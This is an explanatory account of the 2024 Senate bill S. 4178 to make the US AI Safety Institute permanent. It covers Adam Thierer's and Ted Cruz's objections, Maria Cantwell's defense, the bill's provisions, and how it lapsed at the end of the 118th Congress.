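# Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute and the fight over making the US AI Safety Institute permanent

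## The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 bill to write it into law

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. In 2024 the Senate considered the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act* (S. 4178), a bill to establish the office by law so that no president or secretary could abolish it alone. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned that bills of this kind could turn a voluntary standards body into a regulator in practice. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas fought the bill in committee.

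### NIST and its new office

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Bloomberg Government (2024), in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, calls it a "nonregulatory agency" best known for more than a century of work in the physical sciences. Its radiation laboratory supports the accuracy of every mammogram in the country, as Christopher Szakal (2024), a NIST official, notes in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST supplies the reference measurement, and other agencies write and enforce the radiation rules. Similarly, NIST can publish a test or a guideline for AI, but it cannot license or fine AI developers or order them to change or withdraw a model.

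President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced that, at his direction, NIST would set up AISI to evaluate the most advanced models. According to the department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could study new risks. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, as director, and Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, as chief technology officer. The same month, the department launched a supporting consortium with more than 200 members (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated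 to AI Safety*).

NIST funded AISI from its existing research budget, which fell from $890 million in fiscal 2023 to $857 million in fiscal 2024. Szakal's figures show NIST moving up to $10 million of the 2024 money to AISI. For fiscal 2025 the administration requested another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, including AISI. Congress instead extended the 2024 funding structure through September 2025, according to the *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted more money for NIST. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), an appeal from another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, compared the American sum with those announced in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore and found it the lowest.

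AISI had no power to require developers to submit models for testing, so it relied on voluntary agreements. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda set terms for AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release, and that AISI planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding. In October 2024, a national security memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact for this kind of testing and directed it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, but the companies' participation remained voluntary.

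### Soft law, hard law and the missing statute

Soft law is governance by non-binding means, such as voluntary standards, guidance and agreed best practices, while hard law consists of binding rules backed by penalties. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is soft law. It offers organizations that build or use AI a method for finding, measuring and reducing the harm their systems might do. The Commerce Department calls it "a voluntary tool" in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The same text would become hard law if a legislature required developers to follow it or be fined.

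Some of NIST's AI work is based on Acts of Congress and some on presidential orders, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The Framework is voluntary for companies, but section 22A of the NIST Act directs the agency to develop and update it. AISI had no comparable basis in statute. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and a commerce secretary can reorganize the department's offices. The Center for AI Policy therefore warned in November 2024 that "simple department-level action" could change AISI's scope or end it. The department renamed the institute and revised its mission in June 2025. S. 4178 would have written AISI into the NIST Act in a new section, 22B, immediately after the Framework's.

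### What S. 4178 would have done

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on April 18, 2024, and led it with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. On July 31 the committee took up a full replacement text from the same two senators and approved it with amendments, according to the committee's record of its *Executive Session* (2024). The version reported to the full Senate in December contains both texts, with the April one struck out.

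**The institute.** The April bill gave AISI a director of its own, the power to hire staff, sign contracts and accept gifts, and twenty listed functions. The substitute cut the list to seven:

- assessing AI systems and developing best practices for them
- supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws, and sharing test environments with allies
- publishing tools against attacks such as data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data
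- helping industry find and repair weaknesses in its systems
- writing voluntary guidelines for detecting and labeling synthetic content
- cataloging and testing the metrics already in use
- coordinating with institutes abroad

The substitute dropped guidelines on tracking AI incidents, on privacy and other rights, and on documenting datasets and models, as well as the April text's provision for regular capability evaluations. It also changed the description of development practices from "safe" to "reliable and secure." The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, objected to much of this in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), from the opposite side of the debate to Thierer. It complained that the substitute named nobody to lead AISI and that "supporting" red-teaming was weaker than doing it.

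Neither text authorized a sum of money for AISI. Both would have raised the number of technical experts NIST could appoint under a special hiring authority from 15 to 30, and extended that authority to the end of 2035. That limit covers NIST as a whole and does not apply to ordinary staff, but the Future of Life Institute treated 30 as AISI's staffing allowance and found it far too small.

The bill would have given NIST 180 days to establish a consortium of companies of all sizes, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups, and required NIST to consult it at least every quarter. A consortium already existed, so in practice the bill would have made it a legal requirement. The substitute also replaced a single report to Congress on the members' contributions with an annual one.

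The bill defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for rigorous and repeatable testing. The Commerce and Energy Departments would have run a joint testbed program that drew on the National Laboratories and gave priority to security vulnerabilities: autonomous offensive hacking, weaknesses in AI software, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials could have used classified facilities where necessary. The program would have given vendors of foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them.

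The April text put AISI's director in charge of that offer, tied the tests to the Risk Management Framework, included tests for bias, and allowed public reports of the findings. The substitute removed all four features and made the two departments responsible for the offer. It extended the offer to vendors of AI agents and robots built on foundation models, and would have ended the whole testbed program after seven years. A company's confidential material would have been exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and only the company and NIST would have had access to it.

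The bill provided for "grand challenges," public contests with prizes for solving defined technical problems. Possible subjects included chip design and manufacturing and the detection of fentanyl at the border. The substitute added research into how AI models reach their outputs and the repair of obsolete government software. The April bill had required agencies to announce at least three competitions or similar investments within a year after the list of subjects was completed. The substitute made the competitions optional and would have ended the program after five years. A companion section called for a list of 20 public datasets to create or improve for training and evaluating AI.

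Under the bill, federal officials would have sought coalitions with "like-minded governments" on technical standards. The April version listed the "coherent global application of artificial intelligence safety standards" among its aims. The substitute gave the private sector the leading role and added the aim of getting international bodies to adopt American standards. An amendment from Senator Ted Budd excluded China until the US Trade Representative found that it was complying with its World Trade Organization commitments.

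The bill would have given the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, a year to report on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI. The report was to cover federal statutes and regulations that affect innovation and the ability of companies of all sizes to compete, as well as the effect of voluntary standards developed with federal help. The drafters thus left open the possibility that even voluntary standards might hold companies back, which is close to Thierer's argument.

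The committee added three more provisions in July. One, from Young, created a nonprofit foundation to raise private donations for NIST's work, which the Future of Life Institute feared might give donors influence over AISI. The other two came from Cruz. The first barred outside fellows and contractors from performing inherently governmental functions and required annual audits of their use. The second required the president to prohibit federal agencies from recommending, among other things, that developers design AI to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups or conduct equity assessments before releasing a system. This would have limited what AISI could recommend, even in voluntary guidelines. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, singled out that amendment as an attack on AI ethics provisions.

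### Which words bind, and whom

The sponsors put "voluntary" in the heading of the bill's first title and repeated it wherever companies might otherwise have had an obligation to the government. AISI was to work from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and to support "voluntary, consensus-based technical standards." The bill also included two rules of construction, clauses that govern how courts read a statute. One denied NIST's director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect" before the Act. The other provided that nothing in the testbed section required anyone to disclose information, including trade secrets.

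Neither version of S. 4178 required AI companies to submit models, follow standards or report incidents. The bill's requirements applied almost entirely to federal officials, and its conditions on companies applied only to those that sought benefits under it. The substitute barred firms controlled by certain foreign governments, including China's, from AISI's resources, and it limited corporate prizes to companies incorporated and based in the United States.

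These safeguards concern only NIST's own formal powers. They would not have stopped a state legislature or another federal agency with rulemaking power from making an AISI guideline mandatory, and they don't address whether a company might feel obliged to follow advice from the office that tests its models. Thierer's warning was about effects in practice, so the bill's text can show that it did not formally create a regulator, but it can't settle whether regulation would have developed around the institute anyway.

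A House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497), set tighter limits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on September 9, 2024 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST, authorized $10 million for its first year and ended it after six, with no testbed program or prizes. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers, gave no federal or state agency regulatory authority, and barred all of them from using information a company had shared with NIST under the Act to regulate that company. The Future of Life Institute called this ban "highly risky" because it would apply even when the information revealed a danger that required urgent intervention.

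## The case against: Thierer's warning and Cruz's objections

Thierer had defended soft law for years before anyone proposed to codify AISI in statute. In 2018, he and two colleagues published a law-review article called *Soft Law for Hard Problems*. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, he praised NIST's Risk Management Framework for helping developers address risks flexibly. He also told the subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI was no substitute for a policy set by Congress. A later president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen," which he saw as another reason for Congress to establish something more stable. He worried about what might happen to voluntary standards once officials and legislators began to rely on them.

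### Thierer's position from April to November 2024

On April 24, six days after S. 4178 was introduced, Thierer compared it in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024) with two other Senate bills and placed it between them in strictness. The milder bill, from Senators Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn, would have required a report on American participation in standards bodies, created a web portal and funded a $10 million pilot program to host standards meetings. The stricter bill, from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would have attached penalties to some standards.

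Thierer favored all three bills on balance. He called their approach "far less onerous in practice" than licensing AI developers through a new agency, and he preferred it to compulsory audits. He also credited the bills with putting "at least a small degree of constraint" on an administration that he accused of making AI policy without Congress. In the same article, he warned that policymakers might turn a process for encouraging good practice into "a backdoor regulatory regime" that could escape legal accountability. That warning applied to all three bills. *Welcome to the Techlash*, a commentary on the R Street Institute's site, applies a similar phrase of his to S. 4178 alone, but the passage it quotes is about Biden's executive order.

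Thierer returned to the subject on July 22 in *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill*, published by the R Street Institute. Senator John Hickenlooper had proposed the VET AI Act, under which NIST would write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors of AI systems. Thierer added the bill to his comparison and warned that the Commerce Department could become "America's de facto AI bureau." He meant the whole department, including the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. He conceded that neither NIST nor NTIA had formal authority over private AI systems. He advised lawmakers to limit the department's discretion and keep its standards as voluntary as possible, but did not ask them to reject S. 4178.

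In July 2024, Thierer praised the four Senate bills, S. 4178 among them, for proposing no "new technocratic AI bureaucracies." His language had hardened by November 7, two days after Donald Trump's election victory. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), he wondered whether Republicans would consent to "a new AI bureaucracy devised by Biden" or move decisions back to the White House. This was still a forecast about Republicans, not advice to them. In December, he mentioned AI safety institutes only in passing, and without criticism, in a podcast from Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2024), *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report*.

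### How voluntary standards could come to bind

Thierer's April and July articles together describe how a standards office could become a de facto regulator, meaning a body without legal power whose guidance companies still feel obliged to follow.

The case against begins with the discretion involved in testing for safety. Safety has no natural unit of measurement, so whoever designs a safety test also decides what counts as failing it. Thierer, quoting earlier R Street research, argued that "there are no binary metrics" for the correct amount of privacy, safety or security in a system. He thought the Senate bills left much of this choice to NIST and NTIA. He also had evidence that AISI would interpret its task broadly, because its director had recently said that it would look at "societal harm perpetuated by frontier models and systems." However, Thierer was commenting on the April version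 of S. 4178. The substitute that the committee approved nine days later was narrower and omitted the guidelines on privacy and other rights.

AISI's director also said the office would be "sharing feedback with model developers" about safeguards they might need before releasing a model. A company can ignore feedback it receives shortly before a launch, but if the model later causes harm, the company will have to explain why it disregarded a government warning. AISI's August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for this kind of early access and advice, so Thierer was right about how the office would work.

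Advice can then turn into jawboning, informal government pressure on companies to change their conduct without a rule or order. Thierer worried most that officials might "lean on AI innovators to punish disfavored speech." A company that gave way would have no formal decision to appeal. He gave no example of NIST or AISI pressuring an AI developer this way, so this part of the argument was a prediction based on the incentives of officials and companies.

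Finally, legislators can attach penalties to standards that companies accepted because they were voluntary. Thierer had reason to think some officials wanted this. NTIA had concluded in March 2024 that "some AI accountability measures should be required," and Colorado and New York City had already passed laws requiring audits or impact assessments. He also pointed out that Hickenlooper cosponsored both S. 4178 and the Thune-Klobuchar bill. Auditors under the VET AI Act could use the standards developed under those bills as benchmarks, and an audit that began as optional could end up as proof of compliance.

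### The Thune-Klobuchar bill as a test case

The Thune-Klobuchar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act*, shows how the last step might have worked. Thierer analyzed the original version in December 2023 in the R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*. He wrote that the bill divided the systems it covered into two classes. "Critical-impact" systems were those involved in critical infrastructure, criminal justice, national security or biometric data. "High-impact" systems were those built to make decisions about matters such as housing, employment, credit or healthcare, where the decisions posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

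A developer of a critical-impact system would have had to give the Commerce Department a risk assessment 30 days before release and update it afterwards. The developer would also have had to test the system and certify that it met standards developed with NIST's help. High-impact systems would have required a report on design and safety plans before launch and every year after that. The department could have fined companies that did not comply or barred them from deploying their systems.

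Suppose NIST publishes a method for testing whether face-recognition software makes more errors in poor light. A company that sells such software to police forces can adopt the method, adapt it or ignore it. If the Thune-Klobuchar bill became law and the department included the method in its certification standards, the company would have to use it or risk a fine and a ban, even though NIST had not changed its guidance or gained any power to punish.

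Yet Thierer liked this bill. He called it a possible "basis for workable compromise," and at a congressional hearing in June 2024 he "offered strong support" for it, according to a press report on the R Street Institute's site, *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*. But he wrote that the Commerce Department might become a "de facto licensing regulator" if it interpreted its powers too broadly, and he wanted Congress to narrow the definitions and make clear that it did not intend that outcome. He could accept some penalties if Congress enacted them openly and for defined kinds of system. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in April that every step to "add teeth" to NIST's framework brought it closer to a cumbersome regulatory regime. He probably thought the bill was much better than licensing and somewhat worse than leaving the framework alone.

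The example also weakens the case against S. 4178 in particular. Congress would have had to impose the penalties through a separate law, which it could have passed whether or not S. 4178 made AISI permanent. The Thune-Klobuchar bill relied on NIST's Risk Management Framework, which already had a basis in statute. But the danger was not remote, since the Commerce Committee approved S. 4178, the VET AI Act and the Thune-Klobuchar bill on the same day, as MeriTalk reported. The penalties also had a Republican sponsor in Thune, who presented his bill as "basic rules of the road" that would also limit government intervention, according to his Senate office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

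### Loper Bright and Murthy

Thierer thought two Supreme Court decisions from the summer of 2024 made informal regulation more likely. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on June 28, the Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. According to Ballotpedia's *Chevron doctrine*, federal courts may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because the law is ambiguous. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is therefore more likely to lose in court.

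In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. It held that the challengers lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and so did not decide whether the pressure had violated the First Amendment. Thierer concluded that, for the time being, officials still had wide freedom to pressure companies informally.

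A 2024 Fortune commentary treated *Loper Bright* as a setback for agency rulemaking in fast-moving fields such as AI. Thierer agreed that formal rules had become harder to defend but expected agencies to rely more on guidance and persuasion instead. He had published an essay on July 2 titled *Why the End of Chevron Deference is Largely Meaningless for AI Policy*.

The argument is plausible for agencies that can make rules and might now choose to recommend NIST's standards instead. It applies less directly to NIST, which had no AI regulations to lose. Thierer said only that the decisions "could" have this combined effect. *Murthy* also left the constitutional question open, so a company with clearer evidence of injury might still win a similar case.

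### Cruz's case and how much of it Thierer shared

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was far more hostile. Before the markup, where the committee amended and voted on the bill, he filed an amendment to replace its entire text, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). He attacked the day's AI bills as a group in his prepared statement of July 31, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He made his specific complaints about S. 4178 later in the session, while arguing for his amendments.

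Cruz's statement focused on regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established companies it is supposed to control. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the resulting bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors. Thierer called capture "a legitimate concern" with a long history in information technology, but he gave it a few sentences and attributed the worry about these bills to "some analysts." Neither man showed how AISI's work would have disadvantaged a particular competitor. Large companies' support for the institute is consistent with capture, but also with simply wanting common tests. An office that cannot bind anyone can do little to hold back rivals unless customers, courts or regulators later treat its standards as compulsory, so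 Cruz's argument needs something like Thierer's mechanism.

Cruz dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical" and said that nobody had seen such damage. Thierer also complained in his March testimony about policy inspired by science fiction. In the markup, Cantwell replied that AI was already causing harm, such as when companies use personal data to raise prices, according to the Forbes transcript. She did not address Cruz's point about existential danger. But Cruz accepted that Congress could act now against some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities and fake sexual images of real people. The testing program in S. 4178 prioritized security vulnerabilities, so his description of the bill as a response to imaginary dangers was incomplete.

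Cruz also objected to rules about bias, disinformation and climate change. NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental impacts and "systemic biases" among its risks, and Cruz said the bill would let a "radical" institute make that framework "the standard for regulating AI." He predicted that every AI product would need an environmental assessment. Thierer shared the concern about political pressure on AI systems, but he saw it coming from both parties. In November he warned that conservative campaigns against "woke AI," however well-intended, threatened to politicize AI policy further.

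Thierer and Cruz agreed most closely on foreign competition. Both praised the Clinton administration's light regulation of the early internet, contrasted it with European rules and feared that similar rules would help China. Cruz credited the American approach with making the US economy nearly 50 percent larger than the European Union's, though many other things affect the size of an economy. Thierer gave more relevant evidence in March, when he noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, but this figure does not separate the effect of regulation from that of capital markets or the size of the American market. Cruz added that cooperation with foreign safety institutes might "backdoor the EU's regulations" into American agencies.

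Cruz wanted narrow laws against particular abuses and tried to replace S. 4178, while Thierer wanted to keep NIST's role voluntary and limit its discretion. Thierer's July article appeared nine days before Cruz's statement, and neither the November article nor the December podcast mentions Cruz's objections to the bill. No 2024 title in Thierer's list of publications names Cruz, though the essays themselves could contain a supportive remark. A year later, the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* praised Cruz by name, but for a different proposal. The 2024 record shows agreement in substance on several points, but no endorsement of Cruz's case against S. 4178.

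### Cantwell's reply

Before Cruz spoke, Cantwell had told the committee, as her main defense of the bill, that it did "not include any new requirement on companies." The bill's limits on enforcement support her and contradict Cruz's claim that the bill gave AISI authority to make NIST's framework the standard for regulation. The environmental assessments he predicted would have required action by another agency or a later Congress.

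Cantwell's reply is a weaker answer to Thierer, who was concerned about advice that companies were legally free to refuse. Her defense of standards supports part of his premise. She told the committee that standards and related regulations affected about 93 percent of global trade. If so, a standard can have large consequences for a company even when nobody orders the company to follow it. Cantwell took this as a reason for the government to help write good standards, while Thierer thought it a reason to watch closely how much the government steered them.

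How companies respond to AISI's suggestions could help settle the disagreement. If developers regularly declined them without consequence, the voluntary label would be accurate. Thierer would have a strong case if developers delayed or altered models on advice they considered mistaken because they feared an investigation or losing a government contract. Neither side had such evidence at the time of the markup, a month before AISI announced its first testing agreements.

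### Legal authority and legal limits

Paul Winfree, a former Trump White House official who led the Economic Policy Innovation Center, a think tank, criticized AISI in National Review in October 2024. In *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, he argued that the institute lacked accountability because Congress had neither created it nor appropriated money for it. He also thought the AI industry had captured it, and he urged Congress to reject any attempt to write it into law.

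His evidence does not fully support his legal claim, since he named no law that the institute had broken. He also wrote that the institute appeared to be benefiting from $337 million taken from a rural broadband program, but he offered no document to support this. That sum is about seven times what the administration had requested for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025.

His conclusion also contains a tension, because if AISI's problem was that Congress had never authorized it, Congress could pass a law authorizing it and defining what it was allowed to do. Winfree could answer that authorizing a captured office only makes the capture permanent. But that objection is to the institute's staff and allies, and it would apply even if AISI's legal basis were perfect.

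Thierer had recognized in April that legislation could restrain the executive, and the limits in S. 4178 and the House bill, H.R. 9497, show how this might have worked. For example, the House bill's ban on regulatory use of shared information would have made it safer for developers to be candid with their testers. Such clauses can block some of the ways advice turns into regulation, but they can't stop a later Congress from adding penalties, and they do little about pressure that officials apply in private. The Senate substitute may even have been weaker than the April text on private pressure, because it dropped a provision for public reports on voluntary test results. Those reports would have given outsiders some view of what the government was telling developers.

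## The case for a permanent institute, and how the bill failed

Like Thierer, supporters of S. 4178 wanted AISI to remain a voluntary body. They argued for a statute because companies get little from a voluntary office they can't count on to survive the next election.

### What a statute would add

AISI depended on Biden's executive order, and in July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal the order. MeriTalk wrote after the markup that the institute's survival beyond that year was in some doubt unless Congress acted. A developer that works with AISI has to give government staff access to unreleased models and fit their tests into its own schedule, which makes less sense if the office may soon disappear. In October, Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, urged Congress to provide "certainty" by authorizing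 AISI permanently, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Thierer had similarly complained in March about policy that rests on executive orders.

Supporters also expected AISI to help companies that buy AI. In a July letter to congressional leaders, they argued that many businesses had held back from using AI partly because of the risks. They cited a survey in which about half of small-business owners saw data privacy and uncertain regulation as barriers. A retailer cannot easily design its own tests for a chatbot, but it can ask vendors whether they follow a published NIST method. The signatories offered NIST's voluntary Privacy Framework as a precedent, since some companies that adopted it had found that it set them apart from competitors.

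This argument, like Cantwell's, depends on voluntary standards influencing what customers buy, which also worried Thierer. A vendor that ignores a NIST guideline it considers mistaken may lose customers, so it matters a lot how good the guidelines are and how easily companies can get a bad one changed.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a more practical reason in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. He said the government could not afford to hire AI experts for every department, but all departments could draw on a group "nested in NIST." Companies would also benefit from dealing with one technical office instead of answering similar questions from several agencies. Some tests also require knowledge held by the government. A private auditor can check a hiring tool for errors but is poorly placed to judge whether a model gives useful advice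 on nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant information is secret. The joint testbeds with the National Laboratories would have been used for such tests.

Finally, the July signatories warned that without a body like AISI the country "risks ceding leadership" to others already working on AI metrics and standards, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reports. Supporters feared that foreign governments would write the rules if Americans stayed away, whereas Cruz thought cooperation abroad would import European rules. The supporters' point is a good one for companies that want a single test to satisfy many markets, but it is less decisive as an argument for this bill, because NIST and private American experts could take part in standards work without a permanent AISI.

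### The coalition and the charge of capture

The July letter went out two days before the markup. Its 49 signatories included Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Free Software Foundation. The committee presented the letter as a call to pass S. 4178, but the signatories had asked Congress to authorize AISI and had not named a bill.

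ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a second letter on October 21, this time to the leaders of both chambers, with 66 signatories. New signatories included Anthropic, Google, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories named S. 4178 and the House bill, H.R. 9497, and asked the two chambers to agree on a final text and provide the money to carry it out. The Future of Life Institute, which criticized both bills, signed in July but not in October.

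The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Future of AI Innovation Act*, lists eight Senate cosponsors, four of them Republicans: Young, Rounds, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. Blackburn supported the bill partly for deregulatory reasons. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she praised its provisions on finding regulatory barriers to innovation and the work it would give Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is in her state.

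The letters show that leading AI developers did not regard a permanent institute as a threat. This counts against Cruz's claim that the bill would handicap American AI, but it is weaker evidence against Thierer, because large developers have lawyers and testing staff and may tolerate informal obligations that would hurt a smaller firm. Smaller companies and open-source groups such as Clarifai and EleutherAI also signed both letters, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to shut them out. Other signatories had a more direct interest, such as BABL AI, which audits algorithms, and Trustible, which sells software for AI governance. Both could expect more business if companies adopted common standards. Cruz had predicted that overly broad regulation would enrich the "consultant and contractor class."

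Industry support for the bill also gave Cruz's side an argument against it. Before the markup, a senior Republican aide told Axios that there was evidence of regulatory capture and pointed to government officials who had worked for technology companies. In committee, Cruz called AISI an institute run by "White House political officials and members of big tech," as MeriTalk reported. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let AISI test their models and were also lobbying to make it permanent. Critics could reasonably ask how independent AISI would be when testing those models. One of Cruz's successful amendments partly addressed this concern by requiring annual audits that would have identified who was paying AISI's outside fellows and contractors.

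### The delayed markup

The committee scheduled the bill for a markup in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Axios attributed the repeated delays to policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts. By late July, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the session, and was negotiating with Cantwell over which bills the committee would consider and how to change them.

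His most ambitious amendment would have replaced the entire text of S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations found in Biden's executive order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights (a set of nonbinding principles from 2022) or similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. According to Axios (2024), no other senator supported the amendment.

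Cruz also tried and failed to remove the provision establishing AISI and to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit authority from Congress. According to DLA Piper's summary, Republican amendments at the session lost mostly along party lines, so Cruz probably had more support for some of them than for the moratorium.

On July 31, the committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Apparently no senator insisted on a roll call. The same day, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have established a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, by a roll call vote of 19 to 7.

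### What the equity amendment would have forbidden

Cruz's amendment on equity and bias is section 304 in the U.S. Congress print of the bill. It would have given the president seven days after enactment to prohibit any federal action or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed concepts. Nine are general statements about race and sex, such as claims that some races are superior by nature or that racism is basic to American society. The other four concern AI and other automated systems:

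- Designers should make systems equitable in a way that prevents disparate impacts, meaning worse results for a protected group even where nobody intended to discriminate.
- Developers should modify input data to prevent such impacts.
- Developers should assess a system's effects on equity before deploying it.
- Agencies should review input data to make sure that a system fits their view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

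If AISI had found that a résumé-screening tool rejected women more often than men, the amendment might not have stopped the institute from publishing the two rejection rates. But AISI could not have recommended, even as voluntary advice, that the developer change the training data to reduce the difference.

By banning recommendations as well as requirements, Cruz assumed, as Thierer had, that nonbinding guidance could change how companies behave. The fourth item on AI also matches Thierer's concern that officials might press developers over disfavored speech. The first three go well beyond that concern, because they would have committed the government to one side of a dispute about bias and forbidden its technical staff to advise otherwise.

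Democrats had the votes to defeat this amendment, as they had defeated several of Cruz's others. The Senate Commerce Committee record does not explain why Cantwell let it through, and her published statement on the bill's approval doesn't mention it. She had a practical motive, since Cruz could have delayed all 33 bills on the agenda. Democrats could also have tried to remove the language later, on the Senate floor or in negotiations with the House, but section 304 was still in the text that Cantwell reported in December.

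### The search for a year-end vehicle

The committee finished its work just before the August recess of an election year. Another law firm, Mintz, considered passage unlikely in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), but expected Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to try attaching AI measures to a bill that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Tony Samp, DLA Piper's head of AI policy, told Axios that November and December had "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation."

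By October, the House Science Committee had approved H.R. 9497, and congressional leaders were considering an AI package for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024). On November 5, election day, Axios (2024) listed S. 4178 among the research bills lawmakers hoped to pass. Schumer was negotiating with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had earlier said he was wary of "red tape." A source said the talks were going well.

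The election gave Republicans the presidency and the Senate, and they were on course to keep the House. A week later, Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and said Republicans had little incentive to make deals when they could wait until they had control. It described the annual defense bill as the only driving force left for AI legislation. Daniel Castro was vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose Center for Data Innovation had signed both letters. In Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), he said lawmakers might "hit pause" until the next session because Republicans were concerned that AISI's remit was too broad.

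Obernolte, the Republican who had introduced the House bill, told NOTUS he was still "highly confident" that at least part of it would move, and Rounds, also a Republican, added his name to S. 4178 after the election. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, thought Republicans would reject anything that might cost money or be portrayed as regulation, and he said a bill without more money was "just noise."

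Negotiators released the defense bill on December 7. It established an AI security center inside the National Security Agency but did not include the institute. Axios (2024) reported that the package Schumer and Johnson had been working on "didn't materialize." The year-end spending bill, released ten days later, also omitted the additional AI regulation bills their sponsors had fought for, according to Axios (2024). That draft included the Take It Down Act, Cruz's own bill against fake sexual images.

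Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called its AI provisions the first passed by the 118th Congress, and probably the only ones. The same day, more than four months after the markup, Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, as the Congressional Record on GovInfo shows. The Senate placed it on its calendar as number 725, the last entry in the U.S. Congress action history. The bill never received a floor vote and lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

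### Why the bill failed

Axios gave the most direct explanation on December 12, reporting that lawmakers had hoped to include S. 4178 and other AI bills in must-pass legislation, but a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, held out. Negotiators usually add outside measures to such legislation only when the leaders of the responsible committee agree, which can give one senator a great deal of power. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee.

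Schumer blamed Senate Republicans more broadly, saying that he and Johnson had agreed to complete AI legislation by the end of the year but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He had an interest in blaming the other party, though the reports from early November fit his account of the timing. Cruz had opposed the bill since at least July, but the election made his opposition more effective because he and his allies could now simply wait.

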